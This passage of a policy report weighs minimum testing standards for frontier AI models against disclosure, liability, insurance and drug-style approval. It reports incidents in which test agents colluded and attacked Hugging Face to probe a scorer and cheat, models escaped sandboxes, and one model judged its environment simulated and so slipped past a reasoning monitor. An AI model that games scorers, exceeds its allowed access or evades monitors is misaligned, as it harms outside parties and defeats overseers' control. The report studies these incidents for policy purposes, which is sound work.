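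Light testing can also make progress look slower than it is. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger token limit. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. AISI's simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

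These figures cover a narrow set of cyber tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the AISI study of token budgets described earlier, also tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks. All the models used the same simple software and could submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, raising the token limit from 64,000 to 5 million improved scores by an average of 11.9 percentage points.

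That gain was 15.5 points when the software showed whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 when it didn't. The researchers also counted a task as solved if any of the submitted answers was right. This is a fair test of an attacker who can run a piece of code and see whether it works, but it overstates what a novice could do with several conflicting laboratory instructions and no way to tell which is correct.

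Some tests need far larger budgets. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. Epoch AI notes that many software benchmarks spend only $1 to $10 per task, whereas one large MirrorCode run cost $2,600 and took 19 days. A testing period of 20 business days would leave time for one such run, but not for repeating it if it had a fault.

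### Where extra effort stopped paying

On several tests, extra effort made almost no difference:

| Test | Lighter effort | Heavier effort | Change in result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber tasks | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens | Horizon rose from about 2 to 14 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 tokens | 5 million tokens | +11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | +11.7 points |
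| TerminalBench (software tasks) | 7.3 million tokens | 10 million tokens | +1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | 16 million tokens | 30 million tokens | +0.3 points |
| HealthBench (health questions) | 16,000 tokens | 10 million tokens | +0.3 points |
| METR tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 million tokens | 32 million tokens | Horizon barely changed |

Raising token limits beyond those evaluators already use improved results on software tests only slightly, partly because those limits were already high. AISI found that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, but most of that improvement came before the existing limits.

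Better tools can also stop improving results. METR (2026) checked whether specialised coding products would reveal more ability than the general software it normally uses to run models. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 with OpenAI's Codex. When METR resampled its results many times to allow for chance, Claude Code beat the general software in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling the tokens available to Claude Code barely changed the result.

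METR's evaluator gained more from reading failed runs. In some, the scoring program had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. The specialised products also behaved in ways suited to working with people. For example, GPT-5 with Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user.

Tools seem to have made a bigger difference a few years ago. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that on certain tasks, elicitation affected results much more than the model version did. Perhaps newer models need less help, or METR's general software has caught up. METR still treats its time horizons as lower bounds, and *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites its warning that good elicitation can make a very large difference.

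The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argues in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that returns to test-time compute diminish and that performance eventually levels off. AISI's cyber results agree with the first claim, since each doubling of tokens adds about the same amount to the success rate. But all ten models AISI tested on the shorter cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so any levelling-off would come beyond that point.

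More attempts can lower a score if they split a fixed budget. On FrontierMath, three of the six models in AISI's study did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten shorter attempts raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. A rule that prescribed ten attempts without raising the total budget would therefore raise scores on some tests and lower them on others.

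Evaluators can use cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, to decide when to stop increasing the test budget. AISI and the security company Irregular found that it falls as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and then rises as models use tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker who cared about money would choose the budget where cost per success is lowest. An attacker with a government's resources might spend well beyond that, so evaluators concerned with that threat should too.

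Overall, the evidence supports a minimum testing standard that rules out very small budgets, missing tools and failures that nobody reads. It gives much less support for requiring ever more effort on every test.

### When does a minimum pay for itself?

A minimum pays for itself if it prevents more expected harm than it costs:

required reduction in the chance of harm = cost of the minimum ÷ size of the harm

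The table compares two levels of minimum testing. One causes the $130 million delay. The other fits alongside other preparations for release, so it adds only the cost of testing, which we generously estimated earlier at $2.1 million.

| Harm prevented | Required reduction if the minimum costs $130 million | If it costs $2.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 13 percentage points | 0.21 points |
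| $10 billion | 1.3 points | 0.021 points |
| $100 billion | 0.13 points | 0.0021 points |
| $1 trillion | 0.013 points | 0.00021 points |

If a regulator values each life at $10 million, a $100 billion disaster is equivalent to 10,000 deaths. At $130 million per release and ten releases a year, a testing minimum would cost $1.3 billion a year. To break even, it would have to prevent one such disaster about every 77 years.

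Like the earlier estimate of harm avoided, the reduction in risk is a product. Here the four factors are the chances that the model would cause the harm if the developer released it as planned, that light testing misses the danger, that heavier testing finds it, and that someone acts on the finding in a way that prevents the harm.

Suppose these chances are 2%, 20%, 50% and 65%. Their product is 0.13%, which is just enough to justify a minimum costing $130 million if the harm is $100 billion. Halving any one of the chances halves the benefit. Doubling the chance that testing finds a danger is therefore no improvement if the developer becomes half as likely to act on it.

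For a $1 billion harm, the same minimum is almost impossible to justify. Even if the danger were certainly present and each of the other chances were 50%, the reduction would be 12.5 percentage points, slightly less than the 13 needed to justify it. California's definition of a catastrophic risk starts at about this level of harm. The case for a costly delay therefore depends on disasters far larger than the smallest ones the law covers.

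Rare disasters can dominate the calculation. Cutting the chance of a $1 billion harm by 1 percentage point is worth $10 million, and cutting the chance of a $1 trillion harm by 0.012 percentage points is worth $120 million. Together they would justify the $130 million, although nobody could confirm the second figure by counting past disasters. Sceptics can fairly object that a large enough imagined harm will justify almost any rule. The best safeguard is to ask for evidence on each of the four chances and to prefer designs that cost little if the estimates are wrong.

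An attacker who is blocked from using one developer's model may also turn to a rival's. If the chance of that is 60%, blocking the first model prevents only 40% of the harm, and the required reduction for a $100 billion harm rises from 0.13 points to about 0.33. A rule that covers all the leading developers avoids much of this loss, which is another reason to prefer a common minimum to one company's promise.

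False alarms add less to the cost. If heavier testing wrongly held back one release in 50 for another two weeks, the average cost per release would rise by $2.6 million. Holding back a safe model for months would cost much more, so the rule should let developers resolve a doubtful test result quickly.

A minimum costs less for a developer with less revenue, even though its model could do as much harm as a larger developer's. For a company with $500 million in revenue, testing and a two-week delay would cost about $3.1 million on the earlier assumptions. To justify that cost, the minimum would need to cut the chance of a $1 billion harm by only 0.31 percentage points. Testing a small company's dangerous model therefore costs little compared with the harm the model could do, although the company may need help paying for it.

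### Harm done by the tests themselves

In 2026, models under evaluation entered the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. These incidents show that outsiders can bear the consequences of a developer's choices, and that testing carries its own risk.

In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many had started looking for ways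 to cheat after being given impossible tasks by mistake.

Better test design might have removed one cause of the attack. But the records were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators had to depend heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. Their picture of the agents' motives may therefore be incomplete.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents involving single models. It identified three in its first review, which covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In August the company found a fourth in records it had missed in the first review. According to its September assessment, all four took place in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without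 the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

The first review gives a rough rate of one incident per 47,000 runs. If a testing minimum added 2,000 runs per release with the same weaknesses, the chance of an incident would be about 4%. If an incident did $100 million of damage, this would add about $4 million to the expected cost of each release. If it did $10 billion, the added cost would exceed $400 million, which could outweigh the benefit of the testing. The true rate could be much lower with properly isolated tests, or higher for newer models and longer runs.

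Moving tests from developers to a public body doesn't remove the risk of incidents. AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. The evaluators had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in the incidents. More days spent on its existing tests might have found nothing either, because it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The incidents may therefore not prove that developers test too little, though supporters of a minimum might cite them as proof.

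Once Anthropic built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. If the runs were independent, two would have had about a 96% chance of revealing the problem. Two newer models misbehaved in roughly 30% of runs, but Anthropic isn't sure how well simulation results predict real-world behaviour. The evidence favours giving evaluators time to invent new tests over making them repeat old ones.

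A minimum standard for elicitation should also set conditions for containment. These could include an independent check that the test environment is closed, written limits on which systems the model may access, and monitors that can stop a run. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

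Containment may get harder as agents improve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers warned better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. The most dangerous tests may therefore need to be limited to a few closely watched runs, even where more runs would give a more precise score.

### What the novice biology trial found

The laboratory trial mentioned earlier offers some evidence that mid-2025 AI models helped people with practical biology less than test scores implied. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks, 77 worked with AI models and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone. The tasks were harmless but used skills similar to those for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

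Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The difference was not significant. The models had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so filtering doesn't explain the result.

In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through each task. The researchers estimated from the combined results that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with effects ranging from a modest hindrance to substantial help.

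The trial was less informative than its designers had hoped because so few people finished. The designers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The study may also have had an elicitation problem. Participants received four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. But heavier users did no better at cell culture, so more use alone probably would not have improved results. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows laboratory technique better than text does.

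This evidence does little to settle whether the minimum is worth its cost. Suppose that, over the year a model is in use, a novice without AI would have a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion epidemic. If AI made that 1.4 times as likely, it would add $40 million of expected harm. At the upper end of the range, it would add $162 million. The minimum costs $130 million, which falls between the two, and this comparison generously assumes that testing would prevent all the extra harm. The increase for a whole attack may also be larger or smaller than the 1.4-fold increase on one laboratory task.

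The trial is now also out of date. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and by September 2026 Anthropic was assessing Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. On all six benchmarks that AISI analysed task by task, newer models could solve more tasks than older ones. Designing genetic sequences was one of the models' main weaknesses in the trial, and Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology tools that make fewer errors in this work. People have also had more practice with AI.

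This evidence means that the 2025 result can't justify light testing of a 2026 model, though it doesn't prove that a novice with a current model would succeed in a laboratory. The researchers warn against using the 2025 result to estimate the worst case.

### Factors that remain unmeasured

Researchers have partly measured the second and third probabilities in the break-even calculation, that light testing misses a danger and that heavier testing finds it. For example, about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, but nobody knows how often light testing misses an ability that would change a release decision. The evidence is thinner for biology, where results depend on people's hands-on skill as well as the model's answers.

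Experts still have to judge how likely a model is to have a dangerous ability, and how likely that ability is to lead to a disaster. Past releases offer little guidance, because each new generation can do things the previous one couldn't. The share of the harm that the developer would bear is also unknown, and probably shrinks as the disaster gets bigger.

The last chance, that someone acts on the finding, would be easier to measure. Developers could record their assessment of a model after their usual testing and again after the required testing, and tell the regulator what they changed as a result. This would cost almost nothing, but the evidence would build up slowly. Even if the extra testing changed no decisions in 20 releases, the true rate of changed decisions could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. In the $100 billion example, the extra testing would pay for itself if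 it prevented a disaster in just 0.13% of releases.

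## Could disclosure or liability do the job with less burden?

Many opponents of an elicitation minimum accept that developers may test too little but prefer other remedies. Developers could publish more about their tests, pay for the harm their models cause, or make voluntary commitments. All three let developers choose their methods and need not delay a release. Others want the government to approve each model, as it does drugs, which would be stricter than a minimum.

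### The reasoning behind disclosure

California's SB 53 takes a "trust but verify" approach, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out a few months before the law passed. Scott Singer and colleagues explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice. Lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies have much of the expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own safeguards and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those safeguards. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use the evidence to write better rules.

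Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports this design because it leaves room for experiment and bases rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. Disclosure could also lead developers to put more effort into elicitation without a rule requiring it. Developers that test thoroughly want credit for it, and customers may suspect that a developer that reports nothing has tested little. Publishing a method also lets researchers criticise it and competitors copy it.

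But the evidence that lawmakers are waiting for depends on how thoroughly developers test. A developer that gives its model ten attempts and no tools can truthfully report a low score, and lawmakers may conclude that the risk is small. Disclosure without adequate elicitation therefore biases the evidence in favour of leaving the rules as they are.

### Can readers judge the effort from a report?

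Developers' current disclosures usually don't let readers judge how thoroughly a model was tested. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers, five reported nothing about their elicitation methods. Reporting a few numbers would help a great deal. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed every attempt at a task. If the model made ten attempts, a reader can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below 26%. With 100 attempts, the limit falls to 3%. A reader who doesn't know the number of attempts can't calculate a limit.

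Readers would also need the token limit and the tools, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish any of these details. According to Singer and colleagues, California still has to decide how detailed developers' frameworks should be. Requiring these details would add little burden, since developers already have them. If details of a biology test might help an attacker, the developer could send them to the state in confidence.

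### The first year of SB 53

California's AI law didn't require OpenAI to report its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, which was the law's first big test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but only those that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Starting in 2027, the state will publish summaries of incident reports, but they will be anonymous, so customers can't use them to compare developers.

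Compliance checks are also weak. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law holds developers to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to find out whether they keep them. The state must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Employees who run the tests are the most likely to know that a developer cut testing short, but Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reported that late amendments narrowed the group of whistleblowers the law protects.

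It is also unclear how much the law has changed what developers do. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, much of it requires practices that large companies already claimed to follow. That could stop a careless developer from falling far short of those practices, but it gives the others little reason to test more.

Singer and colleagues still consider the law a critical first step. They want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some of them have a stake in the outcome, since one now works at Anthropic and another at the state office that receives incident reports. Even so, the gaps they list match the problems that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

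### When does liability work better than regulation?

Under liability, a developer chooses how much to test but has to compensate people whom its model harms. If it expects to pay for all the harm, it has a financial reason to elicit its model's abilities thoroughly, and no inspector needs to decide how many days of testing are enough.

Steven Shavell, an economist who studies law, compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). The table applies his four considerations to frontier developers.

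| Consideration | Favours | How it applies to frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows the risk better than the regulator | Liability | True of how the model works, but less true of abilities the company hasn't tested for |
| The harm could exceed the company's assets | Regulation | True of the worst disasters, but not of most cyber incidents |
| Victims may not sue, or may be unable to prove their case | Regulation | Depends on whether records link the harm to the model |
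| Running the system costs money | Liability | Courts are needed only after harm, but a minimum costs money at every release |

Developers clearly know more about their models than regulators do, because they trained the models, can examine their internal workings and employ many of the best evaluators. But a developer learns about dangerous abilities mainly by testing for them, so this advantage is smallest when the developer has tested too little.

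Liability can even discourage a developer from testing for dangerous capabilities. If the developer discovers that its model can help design a weapon and releases the model anyway, its own records will help the victims win in court. Courts can reduce this problem by asking what a careful developer would have discovered. In a negligence case, a judge or jury would then decide how much elicitation was reasonable, which amounts to setting a minimum after the harm has happened. Under strict liability, a developer pays however careful it was, so the court doesn't have to decide how much elicitation was reasonable.

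The limit on what a company can pay matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and two more weeks of testing would cut the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If the disaster would do $10 billion of harm, the testing is worth $10 million both to society and to a developer that expects to pay in full. If it would do $1 trillion of harm, the testing is worth $1 billion to society but only $50 million to the developer, because it can't lose more than its $50 billion. The developer would therefore refuse to spend $130 million on the delay, even though society would gain almost eight times that.

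Victims may also struggle to prove their case. A company attacked by an AI agent can often trace the attack through its computer records. Victims of a pathogen would find it much harder to show that one chatbot's advice was decisive if the person who made it spent a year getting help from several models, textbooks and videos. In principle, courts can make up for failed cases by awarding more in successful ones. If victims win a quarter of the time, damages of four times the harm would restore the developer's incentive. But damages for $20 billion of harm would then be $80 billion, more than the developer in the example has.

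Liability costs less to run than thorough testing when harms are small and ordinary. At $2.1 million per release, thoroughly testing ten releases a year across the industry would cost $21 million annually. One $50 million lawsuit every ten years would cost an average of $5 million a year. These figures leave out the harm itself, so the comparison is of little use for catastrophes.

### California's case against OpenAI

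On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

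No court has ruled on these allegations. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The reply raises a difficulty with liability, because a developer that looks for incidents and admits to them gives the state more material for a lawsuit than one that doesn't look.

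The case shows how a public authority can overcome some obstacles to private suits. The Attorney General can act for the whole state without finding every victim and proving each one's loss. Other states were also ready to act. In August, State attorneys general (2026) had told OpenAI to preserve its records because it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws.

Disclosure and liability can also work together. Part of the California case rests on OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure testing, which the state calls misleading. A developer that expects such a suit has reason to keep its promises, but also to make vaguer ones.

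Getting information from a company is difficult even with legal powers. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. A court can order a company to produce more, but that may take months or years. An auditor with regular access could see the records before the next release.

The greatest risk for elicitation is that a ruling would discourage good tests. The complaint criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards while it experimented with its models, but KQED reports that OpenAI switched off its filters to measure the models' abilities accurately. If courts treat the removal itself as careless, developers may leave the safeguards on and report lower abilities. A court would do better to focus on whether OpenAI contained and monitored the models adequately.

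The size of any penalty is hard to predict. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which wouldn't affect OpenAI's behaviour. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. An order to change testing practices could matter more than either sum.

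In November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Such orders make liability more like regulation, because a judge who granted one might have to specify safe testing conditions, probably with less technical help than a regulator would have.

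Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman makes a broader set of claims. It has ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, and seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Because the suit concerns harm from a released product, it may do more than the California case to establish how carefully developers must test before release.

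### Could insurers require better testing?

Insurance could turn a distant risk of being sued into an annual premium. Suppose an insurer offers $1 billion of cover, and thorough testing would cut the chance of a full claim from 1% to 0.5% a year. Expected claims would fall from $10 million to $5 million a year, so the insurer could lower the premium by up to $5 million. A developer would spend $2.1 million on testing to get that discount, but it wouldn't accept a delay costing $130 million.

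Compulsory insurance would also help with developers that have few assets, since the insurer could pay the victims. But a small company might find the premium harder to afford than the testing. Insurers would probably limit their cover to far less than the cost of a catastrophe, because they have little data on past AI disasters and one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

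American nuclear power offers a partial model for AI liability. The Price-Anderson Act requires nuclear operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to an industry pool if an accident at any plant costs more than the insurance covers. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others work. A pool for frontier developers could give them a similar interest in their rivals' testing. But the act also caps the industry's liability, so operators still don't bear the full cost of the worst accidents.

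### Voluntary commitments and embedded evaluators

Developers could promise to test thoroughly without any new law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, have an outside auditor assess whether those controls work, and set up board committees to consider the results. A company could meet all of these commitments while doing very little elicitation.

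Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he predicted the companies would be "policing each other". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the United States will keep relying on self-regulation for now. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

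Competition gives companies a reason to break such promises. In the earlier example of two competing companies, each gains $60 million by testing lightly, whatever its rival does. A company will keep its promise only if it expects to lose more than that by breaking it. If outsiders have a one-in-four chance of discovering the breach, discovery would have to cost the company more than $240 million in lost customers and reputation.

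According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause development near certain danger levels. This doesn't prove that competition was the cause, since a company may also change its policy because it has learned something. But a company gives up the most by pausing when a rival is close behind, so that is also when it has the most reason to drop its promise.

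Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to its staff's, could make promises more credible. They can read failed runs and ask for a version of the model without refusals. They can also start testing before the final version is ready, so they need not add much delay. If they raised the chance of discovering light testing from 25% to 90%, a loss of $67 million would be enough to deter it.

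That improvement depends on whether evaluators are free to report what they see. A company that invites them voluntarily can limit their access, redact their findings (as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment) or decline to invite them again. Evaluators who hope for a job at the company may also hesitate to criticise it. A fixed term, a right to publish and direct contact with a regulator would help, but a company under commercial pressure is unlikely to grant all of these for long unless its rivals must do the same.

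Voluntary schemes also tend to attract the developers that need them least. California's legislature voted in August 2026 for a voluntary framework in which independent organisations would examine developers' safety claims, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*. A careful developer may join to earn customers' trust, while one that tests lightly can stay out.

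### Approval before release

Drug companies can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed their trials and approved it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, in which the government requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a product can go ahead. The testing rules have force because the regulator can refuse approval. Companies test more than they otherwise would, and they try to keep the regulator's trust because they will need approval for their next product too.

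Carpenter and Ezell argue that this system relies on conditions that drugs mostly meet and frontier AI so far doesn't.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule stays the same | Fine-tuning and new tools can change a model's risks |
| Companies that regulators can identify | Companies register the drugs they study | Leading developers are well known, but cheaper training and modification could add many more |
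| Tests that measure the risk | Large trials look for known harms such as liver damage | There are no established indicators of catastrophic risk, and some harms have no precedent |
| Testing that regulators can observe | Regulators see trials and their results | Developers can keep tests private or leave them undocumented |
| Unapproved activity that regulators can detect | Doctors and insurers make secret sales difficult | Large training runs need a lot of computing, but small or foreign ones may go unnoticed |

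Requiring approval only at release would also miss the harm that a model can do earlier. A failed drug usually goes unused, but thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model.

Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of well-defined risks the greatest obstacles to an approval system for AI, but they don't think one is impossible. When American drug law began in 1906, regulators had no power to block most drugs. The law added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, as scientists developed better trials. AI regulation could develop similarly, with reporting rules and elicitation standards producing the knowledge an approval system would need. One danger of waiting is that a catastrophe might happen before that system is in place.

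Approval would still need an elicitation standard. A drug company has to show that its product works, so it has a strong reason to run a trial big enough to detect the benefit. An AI developer seeking approval would want to show that its model can't do something dangerous, and a weak test makes that easier. Requiring approval could therefore reward under-elicitation unless the regulator also specified how hard developers must try to elicit dangerous capabilities.

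Drug regulation also offers evidence about the effects of delay. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the 1962 law, although other changes in research may explain part of the fall. Tomas Philipson and colleagues, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), studied later laws that made companies pay fees for faster reviews. They estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

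But an average can hide the value of stopping one very harmful product. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States.

Deadlines can also weaken a review. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed their data. If the finding is right, AI evaluations that have to finish by a launch date could be weakened in the same way.

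These studies support keeping delays short when the likely harm is limited and reversible. They are a weaker guide to AI catastrophes, because an unsafe drug mainly harms the people who take it, and its maker can withdraw it. They also concern delays of months or years. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in about ten months. In that time, a developer that completes a model every four months would finish two more. Delaying a release by a few weeks to meet a testing minimum would do much less harm.

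Experience with drugs also gives reason to doubt that assessing models only after release would work. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies and had completed 31% of them five years later. The history is more encouraging about foreign competition. Europe used to have looser drug rules than the United States, but it moved towards American standards, and the United States did not loosen its own to match.

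### Which combination answers which objection?

Shavell concluded that liability and regulation usually work best together. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he showed that a government using both should generally set a lower standard than one relying on regulation alone. The standard guards against companies that don't expect to pay for the harm they cause, while liability encourages companies with unusually dangerous products to do more than the standard requires.

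A good answer to the objection from delay is to require a short period of testing for every frontier model and rely on liability to encourage longer tests where a developer has reason to worry. Embedded evaluators would reduce the delay further. Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, so a big jump in a model's abilities should still trigger a longer minimum testing period.

The best answer to the objection that rules favour large developers is to require disclosure from everyone and tier any further duties. A small company can publish the token limits and number of attempts it used in testing at almost no cost. Liability shouldn't replace testing for small companies with models near the frontier, because they have the fewest assets to lose.

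Developers could treat a testing minimum as a box to tick, so it should be backed by detailed disclosure, outside spot checks and liability. If meeting the minimum protected developers from lawsuits, they would have little reason to do more. If courts treated compliance only as evidence of care, a developer that logged 20 days of testing but never read its failed runs could still be liable for harm its model caused.

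People who fear that officials will abuse a power to block models may prefer disclosure and liability, since courts would decide each case on evidence. That is reasonable for harms a developer can pay for, but when it can't, the public would need both a testing minimum and a narrow emergency power to stop a release.
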